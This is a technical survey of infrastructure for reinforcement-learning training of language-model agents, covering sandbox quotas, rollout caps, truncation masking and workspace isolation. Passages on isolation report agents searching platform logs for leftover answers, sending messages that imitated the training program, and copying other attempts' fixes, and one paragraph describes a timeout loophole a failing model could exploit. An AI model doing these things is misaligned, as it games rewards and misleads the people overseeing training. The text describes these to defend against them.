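Suppose a sweep compares 8 settings and runs 8 attempts at each of 64 tasks under each setting, for a total of 8 × 64 × 8 = 4,096 rollouts. The team is allowed up to 1,024 live sandboxes at once, and each rollout keeps its sandbox for 15 minutes on average. Huang and colleagues measured similar lifetimes on DSec, with medians of 15.5 minutes for microVMs and 17.4 minutes for containers.

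*Little's law*, a result from queueing theory, connects these numbers. In a steady state

L = λ × W

where L is the average number of rollouts in progress, λ the number that finish per minute, and W the average minutes each one takes. Here λ = 1,024 / 15, or about 68 per minute, and 4,096 rollouts take about an hour.

Suppose a package server stops responding, and every rollout hangs until a 60-minute limit ends it. The rate falls to 17 rollouts per minute, and the sweep takes four hours.

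| | Average of 15 minutes | All rollouts run to 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts finished per minute | 68 | 17 |
| Time for the sweep | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Virtual CPU-hours, at 2 per sandbox | 2,048 | 8,192 |

The time limit on each rollout therefore sets the sweep's worst-case CPU use. A team with 5,000 CPU-hours left could run two normal sweeps but could not finish one in which every rollout hangs. Under a Slurm allowance without safe mode, the scheduler would kill the hung sweep after about two and a half hours.

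The one-hour figure assumes that all 1,024 places stay full, but they empty near the end of the sweep. A rollout that starts just before the one-hour mark may run for another 60 minutes, so a sweep whose rollouts average 15 minutes can take up to two hours.

At 21 sandboxes per machine, starting all 4,096 of the sweep's sandboxes at once would need 196 machines. The limit of 1,024 at a time reduces that to 49, which leaves 147 machines for other teams. The total machine time is about the same, since 49 machines for an hour equal 196 for a quarter of an hour.

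The order of the rollouts also affects how soon training can continue. If all eight settings share the 1,024 places equally, they all finish after about an hour. If two settings run at a time, with 512 places each, the first pair finishes after about 15 minutes and the last after an hour. The average wait drops from 60 minutes to 37.5, and the first two models can update while the others are still collecting rollouts. In either case, the program should start all eight attempts at a task close together, because it cannot compute their advantages until every attempt has a result.

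Grading needs a second sandbox for each rollout. If grading takes half a minute on average, Little's law gives 68 × 0.5 = 34 grading sandboxes in use at a time. If every test suite ran to a 30-minute limit, the same rate would need about 2,000. The two kinds of sandbox should have separate limits. In Amazon's system, a rollout keeps its first sandbox until grading ends. Under a single limit of 1,024, the sweep would therefore stop if 1,024 rollouts were all waiting for a grading sandbox at once.

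Setting the limit on graders too low also slows training. In an experiment by Yan and colleagues with a pool of 32 grading sandboxes that were replaced slowly, 50.9% of gradings had to wait for a new sandbox, for a median of 38.6 seconds. Waiting for a grading sandbox took up 13.3% of the time between model updates on the path they measured, compared with 4.5–6.8% in runs that created a fresh sandbox for each grading.

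Logs are small as long as the system caps them. With 100 actions per rollout and 10 KB of output kept per action, the sweep stores about 4 GB. On DSec, one agent ran `yes`, a command that prints the same line forever, and the platform recorded tens of gigabytes of output, several times what the entire sweep stores.

### Idle machines or interrupted rollouts

A fixed quota gives a team machines it can count on, but leaves them idle when the team has nothing to run. Verma and colleagues estimated how many extra machines separation would require by repacking real workloads from 15 Borg clusters in a simulator. Keeping production work and other work on separate machines would have taken 20–30% more machines in the median cluster. In a test on five clusters, giving the heaviest users their own clusters would have taken 20–150% more. However, programs ran about 3% slower in shared clusters by one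 comparison. In a second comparison, limited to a single program present on every machine, that program ran 19% faster in dedicated clusters. Verma and colleagues still judged sharing worthwhile.

Runway, which makes video-generating models, had the same choice on its research cluster. According to Runway's *No Idle GPUs*, fixed partitions wasted GPUs and unrestricted sharing guaranteed no one any, so the company chose Kueue to lend out idle reserved machines and take them back when their owners need them.

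Taking machines back interrupts whatever is running on them. If 1,024 rollouts of 15 minutes each are at random stages, killing them all loses an average of 7.5 minutes of work per rollout, or 128 sandbox-hours in total. That is an eighth of the sweep in the worked example, and the GPU time spent generating the model's text is lost too. Discarding interrupted rollouts can also skew training toward short ones, because a 60-minute rollout is four times as likely as a 15-minute one to be running when the eviction comes.

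A scheduler can soften the effects of preemption. Slurm's *Preemption* describes a grace period, zero by default, and a minimum running time before a job can be evicted. If each rollout were a separate job, a 20-minute minimum would let more than half of rollouts finish, given the lifetimes DeepSeek measured, but the machines' owner might wait 20 minutes to get the machines back. Slurm can also suspend a job and resume it later, but suspended jobs stay in memory, which sandboxes usually run out of first.

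DeepSeek routinely preempts GPU training jobs to keep its GPUs busy. In earlier versions of its system, the program that ran the agent's turns was part of the GPU job and ended with it, while the sandbox survived. To recover, the system replayed a log of commands and reused the recorded results, so no command ran twice. Starting with the model DeepSeek-V4.1, that program runs on DSec instead, and a GPU job can reconnect and continue when it gets its machines back.

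In the meantime, DSec pauses the sandboxes. For a container, it freezes the processes and moves their memory to swap space on disk. For a microVM, it saves a snapshot and ends the running process. A paused sandbox resumes when it receives its next command. Huang and colleagues did not include pausing in their performance tests, so it is unclear how much delay it adds. Any elapsed-time limit also has to stop counting during the pause, or rollouts will run out of time while paused.

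When DeepSeek's own machines are more than 80% busy, DSec sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines, which can avoid some interruptions. It sends only sandboxes whose software it has already copied there.

A small fixed quota and a large borrowed one suit a sweep that uses successive halving. The 27 first-round runs can use the borrowed quota because they need many machines only for a short time, and each loses at most one unit of work if evicted. The last run needs few machines but may have completed 26 units of work, so it belongs on the fixed quota, which nobody can reclaim.

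## Caps on actions and tokens, and what a cut-off attempt teaches the model, 2016 to 2026

A quota limits how many rollouts can run at once, but each rollout also needs its own cap, or a few endless attempts would hold their sandboxes indefinitely. A rollout that reaches its cap has neither succeeded nor clearly failed, and researchers still have to decide what the model should learn from it. They faced this problem in simulators before they trained language models as agents.

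### Time limits in simulators

OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks released in 2016, limited the number of steps in its tasks by default, to 1,000 for most robot-control tasks. The simulator reset a robot that was still walking at step 1,000, even though it had not failed, so that it would practise in more varied situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that learning programs commonly and wrongly treated this kind of truncation as a real ending, or *termination*.

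The mistake matters because many of these programs estimate V(s), the total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards. After each step they move the estimate towards a target. The target depends on the reward r for that step, the next state s', and a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less:

- at a true ending, the target is r
- at a truncation, the target is r + γV(s'), as at any ordinary step

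Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step and never falls, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Its future rewards are worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the time limit interrupts it, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A program that treats the interruption as a true ending uses a target of 1. The same state then has a target of 100 when the robot passes through it mid-episode and 1 when time runs out there, so the value estimate settles in between. With the correct target, a simulated one-legged robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

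In other tasks, the limit is part of the task. If a robot has 300 steps to travel as far as it can, nothing after step 300 counts, so r is the right target for the last step.

The same question arises for language-model agents, but the group comparison that Du and colleagues use has no estimate V(s') to apply when an attempt is cut off. If the model will work under the same cap after training, the cap is part of the task and an unfinished attempt is a failure. If developers set the cap only to save machine time, a score of 0 is wrong in the same way as the target of 1 for the robot, because an attempt that would have had a 40% chance of success with more time is worth about 0.4.

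### Caps on turns, tokens, context and time

A language-model agent can run out of several things, and each cap misses something that another one catches.

| Cap | What counts towards it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Each message from the model, with the action it contains | One action can start a script that runs for an hour |
| Generated tokens | The text the model writes | Slow commands and long tool output |
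| Context length | Everything the model has to read at once, including tool output | Earlier steps that the system has dropped from the history |
| Elapsed time | The model, its tools and any waiting | Whether the model or a busy machine caused the delay |

Developers usually combine different kinds of caps. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a report on a coding agent, describes stopping each training rollout when it reached the maximum context, the maximum number of steps, or 20 minutes. In testing, the caps were 100 steps and 64,000 tokens of context.

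An attempt can continue past the context limit if older history is dropped from the agent's input. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ten Turns*, trained a web-search agent that received only the latest 25,000 characters of its history. Its input stayed at or below about 10,000 tokens, even though its longest rollouts generated more than 400,000. The drawback is that the agent can lose track of something it read early on.

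### Scoring an attempt that reached its cap

The simplest rule is to score every unfinished attempt as a failure. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training method for mathematical reasoning that at first penalized truncated answers. Such a penalty discourages everything in the answer, including sound reasoning that was just too long.

*DAPO* tested two alternatives. One left truncated answers out of the update altogether, a technique that developers call *masking* or *overlong filtering*. The other was a graded penalty for length. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, with no deduction up to 16,384 tokens. Between there and the hard limit of 20,480 tokens, the program added

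penalty = (16,384 − length) / 4,096

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earned 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one that used the full length earned 0. Masking raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. An unrelated change then raised it to 38%, and the graded penalty raised it to 41%. Because the changes were made one after another, it is hard to say how much each would have added alone. Graded penalties remain in use. *ReSPO* (2026) describes one that starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches −1 at the response limit.

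The two versions of masking differ in whether cut-off attempts still count in the group's average. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, two pass, three fail and three reach a cap. A pass earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

| What the program does with the three cut-off rollouts | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Advantage of each cut-off rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores them 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
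| Leaves them out before computing the average | +1.22 | −0.82 | None |
| Counts them as 0 in the average, then leaves them out of the update | +1.73 | −0.58 | None |

If the program excludes the cut-off rollouts before assigning credit, two of the five remaining rollouts pass. The measured success rate is now higher, so each pass earns less credit and each failure loses more. The update does not discourage the model from running out of budget.

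*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains a research agent, counts cut-off rollouts in the average but leaves them out of the update. In the example, the advantages of the five finished rollouts add up to +1.73 instead of zero. The update therefore makes finishing a little more likely overall, without discouraging any particular step in the cut-off rollouts.

A program can also test whatever the agent has left behind, as Du and colleagues do when a coding rollout reaches its turn or token cap. If one of the three cut-off rollouts in the example had already fixed the bug, the group would have three passes with an advantage of +1.29 each, and the other five rollouts would have −0.77 each.

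Together AI argues against rewarding attempts that are cut off. An agent may stumble on a correct patch in its first ten steps, fail to notice, and edit unrelated files until its budget runs out. If the tests still pass, a reward would reinforce the aimless edits along with the fix. With all cut-off rollouts masked, an agent earns a reward only when it deliberately submits its work.

### When masking helps and when it backfires

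In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, Together AI found that masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. During a training run with masking, rollouts also came to use more steps and less text per step. *SWE-Master* (2026) applied masking to another coding agent and got the opposite result. Reward declined steadily until training collapsed, while a version that shaped the reward instead stayed stable. The paper's explanation is that its model had already learned from many long example rollouts and its tasks were harder.

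*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many good rollouts were long and regularly hit the token cap, so masking threw away most of the batch. For example, if a group has two passes and six cut-off rollouts, masking leaves two equal scores and therefore no learning signal. Reward went flat, and nothing in the loss (the quantity that training minimises) indicated the cause. Raising the cap fixed the problem.

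Even when enough rollouts survive, masking can change what the model is learning to do. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, studied this in PPO, a training method in which a second network, the *critic*, predicts the reward. That prediction serves as the baseline, as the average does in a group. If the program hides cut-off rollouts from both the model and the critic, then with an accurate critic the update maximises

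E[R | s, C]

which is the expected reward R for task s given C, the event that the rollout finishes. The developers want to maximise E[R | s], which includes unfinished rollouts.

Average reward over all rollouts and average reward over finished rollouts can rank models differently. If unfinished rollouts earn nothing, a model that finishes 90% of its rollouts and averages 0.5 on those has an overall reward of 0.45. A model that finishes 10% and averages 0.8 on those has an overall reward of 0.08, but it scores higher when masking excludes unfinished rollouts. In an experiment on coding problems with a cap of 32,768 tokens, reward among finished rollouts rose while the share of truncated rollouts approached 100%.

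Training without any masking also went badly, with repeated collapses in reward. The most stable run masked cut-off rollouts when updating the model but kept them when training the critic, although truncation still jumped once, near step 160. *SynPlanResearch-R1* does much the same, with a group average in place of the critic. Leaving cut-off rollouts out of that average probably has the same flaw as leaving them out of the critic's training, because the average then estimates reward only among finished rollouts.

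*ScienceIDE* (2026) nevertheless reports that masking clearly succeeded on tasks from scientific software. Mean reward rose from 0.487 to 0.914 with masking, whereas without it reward rose from 0.339 to 0.573 and then collapsed to 0.078. This is only one run of each kind, and the two started at different levels, but the final gap is very large. The share of rollouts that ran out of budget fell from 39.5% to 6.6% on one codebase and from 34.1% to 23.8% on another.

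A high truncation rate therefore does not by itself make masking fail. Whether the model can learn to finish within the cap probably matters more. On the codebase with the larger drop in *ScienceIDE*, rollouts shortened from 34.7 to 24.5 turns because the agent completed tasks sooner. In *What Broke & Why*, the good attempts needed the extra length. On a number puzzle, *VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit from either masking or a graded penalty, and masking produced the longest answers.

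Whichever rule they choose, developers need to track how many rollouts hit each cap, because problems can be slow to show up in the reward. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes a run in which reward had fallen only from 0.430 to 0.403 by the time nearly half of all responses were reaching the token limit and the run was no longer trainable.

### Longer caps and growing caps

Open-source projects had often limited search agents to ten turns or fewer in training. Gao and colleagues argued that an agent cannot learn a long search strategy if training always stops it before the strategy succeeds. They allowed 32 turns for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and 128 turns for a 32-billion-parameter model. On GAIA, a set of questions that require looking up and combining information, the largest model averaged 58.7%, 15 points more than before training. An earlier agent of the same size, trained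 with a small turn limit, scored 28.6%.

The newer of those two agents had a higher cap, but it also had a web browser, harder training questions and a starting model that already reasoned at length. Gao and colleagues did not repeat the training with a lower cap, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from allowing more turns in training. They did test the trained agent with a required minimum number of turns, and its accuracy rose as they raised the minimum, which shows that it could use the extra turns.

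Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Thinking vs. Doing*. They trained the same 12-billion-parameter model to use websites under three step caps and measured how many tasks it completed on two benchmarks.

| Cap during training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Always 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Always 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
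| Growing from 10 to 30 steps | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Training with a constant cap of 30 steps made the model worse at WebVoyager. The agent began exploring aimlessly early on. In a smaller experiment with a cap of 20 steps, the agent at first learned to associate going back and trying random links with success, because many long rollouts that happened to succeed included those moves.

Short caps caused the opposite problem. An agent trained with a cap of 5 steps learned quickly at first but then got worse, and in testing it often stopped too early even though it had many more steps available. The training method helps explain this, because the model learned by imitating only successful rollouts, all of which ended within five steps under this cap.

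The growing cap let the model learn short tasks before it had enough steps to wander. Shen and colleagues multiplied the starting cap by the training round number, up to the maximum, giving caps of 10, 20 and 30 steps. In a small test, this worked better than adding one step per round (32.25% against 29.5%). On GitHub tasks, however, the agent with the growing cap solved 45.2%, partly because it went to a search engine instead of using the site's own filters. The agent that always had 10 steps solved 70.9%.

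Two projects from 2026 developed the idea further. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains a research agent in stages up to a cap of 75 tool calls, after finding that the full cap brought little benefit early in training. A schedule like this has to end at a maximum that someone picks in advance. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, let the cap follow the agent's own successes instead. After each update, their program finds the length that 90% of recent successful rollouts stayed within, adds a fixed margin, and moves the cap part of the way towards the result:

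new cap = (1 − α) × old cap + α × (90th percentile + margin)

With a cap of 50, a 90th percentile of 18, a margin of 5 and α = 0.1, the new cap is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (18 + 5) = 47.3, so the cap can shrink as well as grow. On two benchmarks of tool use, success stopped improving beyond a certain cap while resource use kept rising. The program's cap settled near that point whether it started too low or too high. The program had the best success rates of the methods compared and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step.

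This method can leave the cap too low because it considers only successes that fit within the current cap. It raises the cap only if more than a tenth of those successes come within the margin of it. Suppose an agent solves many tasks in about 10 steps and could solve others in 60. With a cap of 20 and a margin of 5, the 60-step successes never occur and the 10-step ones fall outside the margin, so the cap stays at 20.

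### Telling the agent what remains

An agent without information about its cap cannot plan for it. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump once for a reward of 1 and then lose 1 for every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent that receives the remaining time as an input can learn to do this, while one that doesn't can do no better than never jumping.

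The same information changed the agents' behaviour in larger tests. The simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward in the final steps to gain distance, since a fall would no longer reduce its reward. In another game, where a driver stuck behind a queue of cars could overtake at some risk of a crash, the agent learned to adjust how much risk it took based on the time and distance left.

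The program that runs a language-model agent's turns can add a line such as "12 of 100 turns left" to each message. BATS, a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues summarise, puts the remaining budget into the prompt and adapts the agent's planning to it. An ordinary agent without this information did not benefit from a budget larger than 100 tool calls.

A coding agent that knows it is near its turn limit can submit the patch it has instead of losing its work. Like the robot, it may also take risks it would otherwise avoid, such as submitting an untested patch. Counting the turns so far gives the agent the same information only if the cap never changes, so when the cap grows, the message has to state how many turns remain.

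### One slow rollout and a waiting batch

Caps also limit how long the rest of the system can wait for a slow rollout. In *synchronous* training, the model updates only after every rollout in a batch has ended. The rollouts that Du and colleagues measured took about 15 minutes on average, but the slowest 1% took more than 53. A batch of 64 tasks with eight attempts each has 512 rollouts, and the chance that at least one falls in the slowest 1% is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or 99.4%. If all 512 start together, nearly every batch takes at least 53 minutes, and the average rollout's slot is in use for less than 30% of that time.

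Du and colleagues ran a synchronous job to screen tasks, and it stalled 31 times between batches. The median stall lasted 38.7 minutes and the longest more than two hours. A tighter time limit would have shortened the stalls, but only by cutting off more of the long attempts.

*Asynchronous* training avoids waiting for the longest rollouts. In Gao and colleagues' system, each rollout runs independently, and an update begins as soon as enough of them have finished. A very long rollout joins a later batch, which made a cap of 128 turns practical. *AgentRL* (2025) works similarly, with a trainer that collects whatever is ready after each update.

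Du and colleagues compared synchronous and asynchronous training. In 7.5 hours, the synchronous run completed three updates and the asynchronous run completed seven, partly because the asynchronous run used faster GPUs. After correcting for that, they estimate that each update takes 1.9 hours with synchronous training and 1.0 hours with asynchronous training. Rollouts were still the bottleneck, and the trainer spent 41% to 66% of its time waiting for them, depending on the program that ran the agent.

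The drawback is that some rollouts come from an older version of the model than the one being trained on them. Du and colleagues allow a gap of one version. A strict age limit, like preemption, would affect long rollouts most, so their system saves a partial rollout when new model weights arrive and resumes it afterwards. It keeps such a rollout only if it has an exact record of the earlier text, because the update needs the probability the model gave each token when generating it.

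*Neos* (2026), which trains an agent to search and to reason about images, avoids mixing versions. It works on up to twice as many questions as the update needs and gives each place that frees up to the group with the fewest finished attempts. The update starts once enough groups contain both a success and a failure. Collecting the rollouts for one update consistently takes 80 to 90 minutes, but some of the work goes unused in that update.

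### Separate timeouts for separate stages

Asynchronous training still needs time limits, because a rollout that hangs keeps occupying a sandbox. A sample task from Du and colleagues allows 1,800 seconds to build the environment, 3,000 for the agent and 3,000 for the grader. In the rollouts they measured, 99% of agents finished within 2,801 seconds, so the agent's limit rarely interrupts useful work.

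When a rollout reaches a turn or token cap, the system still tests the agent's work, as described above. It drops rollouts that exceeded the limit on elapsed time or whose environment failed to build, leaving them out of both the group's average and the update. This removed between 2.4% and 7.1% of rollouts, depending on the program that ran the agent.

The distinction makes sense because a busy machine can cause a timeout, while the number of turns depends mainly on the model. But it also lets a model that is going to fail anyway avoid a penalty by running slow commands until time runs out, whereas failing within the time limit gives a negative advantage whenever another attempt passes. Scoring timeouts as failures closes this loophole but penalizes the model for slow machines. Tests of finished models often use this stricter rule. In Epoch AI's reported results for one coding benchmark,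 an agent's timeout counts as a failure and only infrastructure errors are excluded.

Time limits on the grader need the same care. To speed up training, Together AI gave the tests 5 minutes instead of the 30 that the official evaluation allows, and scored a timeout as 0. A correct patch whose tests took longer than 5 minutes would therefore get the same score as a wrong one.

### How tight a cap should be

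A tight cap saves money and produces updates sooner, and Shen and colleagues found that it can also keep a weak model from wandering. Beyond some length, extra turns mostly add cost. A loose cap also lets an agent keep attempting impossible tasks, which contributed to an incident in July 2026.

The main objection to tight caps is that they teach the agent to rush. The agent with the 5-step cap is good evidence for this, since it kept stopping early after the cap was gone. A length penalty can have a similar effect when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose one of eight wrong answers also receives the full penalty. Seven have a reward of −1 and one has −2, so the seven shorter answers each have an advantage of +0.38, and the update makes them more likely even though they are wrong.

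*DAPO* avoids this by discarding groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) compared two versions of this filter while training a small model on school mathematics with a reward that included more than correctness. When the filter discarded groups whose answers had equal correctness, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 76.3%. When it discarded groups whose answers had equal total reward, groups of wrong answers stayed in because their totals differed slightly. Within 40 updates, the average answer shrank from 266 tokens to 14, and accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.0%.

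Tight caps can also make a task look too hard when the model could learn to solve it. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of its attempts, but only a tenth of those successes fit within the cap. The cap lowers the chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success from 83% to 15%, so the model learns nothing from most groups.

The truncation rate alone doesn't show which of these is happening. In tests during one run by Du and colleagues, the share of attempts that used up their budget rose from 1.6% to 5.4% as the model improved. A rule-based classification labeled those attempts as repeating themselves without progress, so a longer cap would probably have helped few of them succeed. A more direct check is to give a sample of cut-off rollouts twice the budget and count how many then succeed. If many do, the cap is stopping the model on tasks it could solve, but if almost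 none do, raising the cap would mainly use more compute.

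## Separate workspaces and credentials for each attempt, 2025 to 2026

An attempt's reward is useful only if it reflects only that attempt's work. The group comparison assumes that the eight attempts at a task are independent, but they usually run at about the same time, often on the same machines. If they share files, processes or caches, one attempt's work can change another's reward.

Suppose two of eight attempts fix a bug and save the fix in a folder that all eight can read. If three others find and copy it, five attempts pass, and each passing attempt gets an advantage of +0.77. The update then encourages looking for another attempt's fix as strongly as writing one. If all six of the others copy it, every attempt passes and the group provides no learning signal.

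Attempts can also interfere with one another by accident. One attempt may replace a package in a shared cache with a version that breaks the others' tests. Another may leave a web server running, and a different attempt's tests may then contact that server instead of their own. Either way, a correct solution can score 0 or a wrong one can score 1.

### Shared layers with a private one on top

Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Sandbox*, put the condition for keeping attempts apart in one line. If W_i is everything that attempt i can write to, then

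W_i ∩ W_j = ∅ whenever i ≠ j

No two attempts can write to the same place, but they may share anything that none of them can change. Private workspaces therefore require few extra resources.

Most of a coding sandbox never changes. The images for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified take up 605 GB, according to Yuan and colleagues, or about 1.2 GB each. A batch with eight attempts at each of 64 tasks would need about 620 GB if every attempt had a full copy, but only about 77 GB, plus whatever the attempts change, if attempts at the same task shared one read-only copy.

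Linux can do this with an *overlay filesystem*, which stacks read-only folders under one writable folder and presents them as a single tree. When a program reads a file, the kernel takes it from the highest layer that contains it. When a program changes a file in a read-only layer, the kernel copies the whole file into the writable layer and changes the copy. When a program deletes such a file, the kernel writes a marker that hides it and leaves the original in place. Deleting the writable layer therefore undoes all the attempt's changes to files in that tree.

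DeepSeek's DSec uses separate layers for the operating system and programming languages, the task's code, and the agent's tools. In one week, Huang and colleagues counted 102,171 task layers for containers and 103 toolkits across the platform. When a toolkit has a new version, DeepSeek rebuilds only that toolkit's layer. If it packed everything for a task into one image, it would have to rebuild every image that contained the toolkit, possibly all 102,171.

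Simpler methods have drawbacks. Mounting a toolkit's folder over an existing one hides the files already there, and a read-only mount breaks tools that write into their own folder, as Python does when it saves compiled code. Unpacking an archive into each sandbox avoids both problems but repeats the same work. When Huang and colleagues replayed a fixed sequence of tool calls, the replay took 79 minutes with archives and 45 with layers. The archives also caused about 5.5 times as much writing to disk.

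Read-only sharing can still leak information between sandboxes. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) points out that sandboxes started from the same image may use the same stored files, and that timing differences can then reveal information, even under gVisor. This is probably a smaller concern in training than direct access, because an agent that can open a neighbour's patch doesn't need to measure timings.

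### Why replacing a sandbox is safer than resetting it

Discarding a sandbox's writable layer removes file changes but may leave processes running. Replacing the whole sandbox removes both. Resetting a sandbox requires finding and undoing each change, so any change the reset procedure doesn't check for remains.

Git, the program that tracks changes to code, can restore a repository with `git reset` and `git clean`, but these don't restore packages installed elsewhere, the home folder or running processes. Yan and colleagues, who built Amazon's Sandman, tested how this affects grading by mixing real patches with leftovers they had planted in the sandboxes. In 787 gradings, sandboxes that had only a plain reset gave 64 wrong results, including all 60 that followed deliberate tampering. Reset code can also be faulty, and one reset at Amazon deleted the task's repository.

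Fresh sandboxes matter most for grading, where anything left over from earlier work can directly change a reward. Amazon's grader applies the patch in a second sandbox, restores the official tests there, and checks that the network access, processor and memory limits, time limit and user account match the settings declared for the task.

Moving the work as a patch can also cause problems. Some task images contain edits that are not in the recorded version of the code, so a patch made against that version may not apply. Amazon's grader then reverts the image's edits and tries again. In one short run, it did this in 165 of 640 gradings, with all 165 coming from six tasks. A patch also leaves out anything the agent changed outside the repository, so a fix that relies on a newly installed package can fail in the grading sandbox. If the task is to set up a running service or configure a machine,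 a patch cannot carry the result at all.

A clean sandbox does not help if the tests are faulty. Before training, Amazon now grades each task's known correct patch, which should pass, and an empty patch, which should fail. The empty patch passed on two tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Amazon had already used both tasks in its largest campaign, and stricter tests later showed that 19–23% of the campaign's passes on these two tasks were wrong.

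### Reusing a grading sandbox after a check

Starting a new sandbox for every grading takes time, so Yan and colleagues also built a way to reuse sandboxes. When a grading sandbox starts, a program records the state of the repository, installed packages, system and home folders, environment settings, time zone and processes. After each grading, the service restores whatever changed or, if it can't, deletes the sandbox. It reuses a sandbox at most eight times and retires it early if a verdict contradicts an earlier one on the same patch.

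How often a check requires a fresh sandbox depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, only 8 of 64,199 checks did. On SWE-Gym, another collection of coding tasks, 593 of 2,505 did (23.7%), mostly because files had been rebuilt or package records had changed. The median check took between 0.23 and 0.51 seconds.

In the experiment with planted leftovers, checked sandboxes gave no wrong results. By default, however, the check skips shared memory and deeply nested installed files, and it cannot repair a sandbox that was already faulty when the program recorded its state. During one training comparison, Amazon regraded patches from reused sandboxes in fresh ones and got the same result for 3,642 of 3,646 gradings. Three of the four disagreements came from a single sandbox with an unexplained fault.

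Reuse cut the number of sandboxes created per grading by a modest 29% compared with a pool of single-use sandboxes kept ready. However, reused sandboxes sat idle between gradings, and creating a new sandbox on demand for each grading used the least sandbox time in replays of eight workloads.

Yan and colleagues also ran six pairs of training runs. One run in each pair used checked reuse and access tokens and left out three unsuitable tasks. The models from those runs passed 46.1% of their attempts at held-out tasks, compared with 48.4% for the others. Because the paired runs differed in all three ways, it is unclear which change, if any, lowered the score. Amazon now starts a fresh sandbox for each grading by default.

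### Answers left over from building and running

At DeepSeek, agents build task environments in ordinary sandboxes, install what the task needs, and save a snapshot from which other sandboxes start. If one of these agents has seen the reference solution and leaves a copy in the snapshot, every later attempt receives it, even in a fresh sandbox, and training rewards the attempts that find it.

DSec removes leftover data from the writable layer before saving the snapshot. Builders and training agents also use separate accounts, which should keep a training agent out of a builder's files.

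Huang and colleagues report that agents also searched the platform's logs and other files for leftover answers, and that some tried to send messages that looked like requests from the training program. DSec now restricts which files and internal connections the agent's commands can use, even when they run as root. These restrictions reduce the problem, but Huang and colleagues do not expect any single mechanism to prevent it. The final tests cannot reliably detect copying either, because a copied answer passes just as an original one does.

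Keeping answers out of the agent's sandbox altogether, as Du and colleagues do with their tests, is safer than hiding them there.

### Five kinds of wall

Layers and fresh sandboxes keep attempts separate only as long as programs don't escape their sandboxes. How difficult it is to escape depends largely on which kernel handles the programs' system calls.

| Wall | Kernel that handles the sandbox's system calls | Main drawback |
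|---|---|---|
| Private folder and namespaces | The host's | Tasks with special system software may not fit |
| Container | The host's | One kernel crash stops every container that shares the kernel |
| gVisor | A program that imitates Linux, one per sandbox | Slower system calls, some missing features |
| MicroVM | A separate Linux kernel | More memory, and the machine must support virtualization |
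| Full virtual machine | A complete operating system | The most memory and other overhead |

*Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* describes two main parts of Google's gVisor. The Sentry acts as the sandbox's kernel, and the Gofer handles the sandbox's access to files. A program that tries to exploit a bug in Linux therefore usually reaches the Sentry instead of the host's kernel. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks this protection below full virtualization because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system. Some programs fail under gVisor because it lacks system calls they need.

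Kata Containers works with ordinary container tools but runs each container in a small virtual machine. According to *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021), a helper program inside the virtual machine receives each command and runs it in a restricted context with its own namespaces and control groups. An attacker would have to escape that context and then the virtual machine to reach the host. A Kata container takes longer to start than an ordinary one.

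### The case for light isolation

Yuan and colleagues argue that most Python projects on GitHub need no special system software, so a full container image for each task wastes space. Their SWE-MiniSandbox gives each attempt a mount namespace and a private folder that looks like the whole file system to the programs inside. A typical stored environment takes about 100 MB.

For the SWE-smith dataset, the stored environments took up 13.5 GB, less than 5% of the 295 GB that container images need. The proportional saving was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where they took up 89 GB instead of 605 GB. Preparing an environment took about 23 seconds instead of 90. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the average rollout took 253 seconds instead of 355. The method also suits researchers who lack permission to manage containers on their clusters.

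Yuan and colleagues kept only the SWE-smith tasks that worked after a standard installation, about 20,000 of 50,000, and suggest containers for tasks with strict system requirements. Every sandbox can access some of the host's system folders and a shared Python installation. If attempts can write to any of these, their workspaces are no longer separate.

*NitroBox* makes a similar case against Docker, which manages all containers through one central process. NitroBox starts, resets and stops each sandbox independently, without root privileges on the host. It also leaves out the features that let different users share a platform (multi-tenancy). It creates sandboxes 10.6 times faster than Docker, resets them 24.6 times faster and deletes them 19.1 times faster. Training a 32-billion-parameter coding model with 32 rollouts at a time took 28.4 hours instead of 40.6, with the same pass rate.

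Faster sandbox creation may help a developer with a different workload much less. At Amazon, waiting for rollout sandboxes took up at most 0.9% of the time between model updates on the path that Yan and colleagues measured. Creating both the rollout sandboxes and the fresh grading sandboxes instantly would still save only a small part of that time.

Leaving out multi-tenancy is reasonable on machines that serve a single training job, although the attempts in that job still share a kernel.

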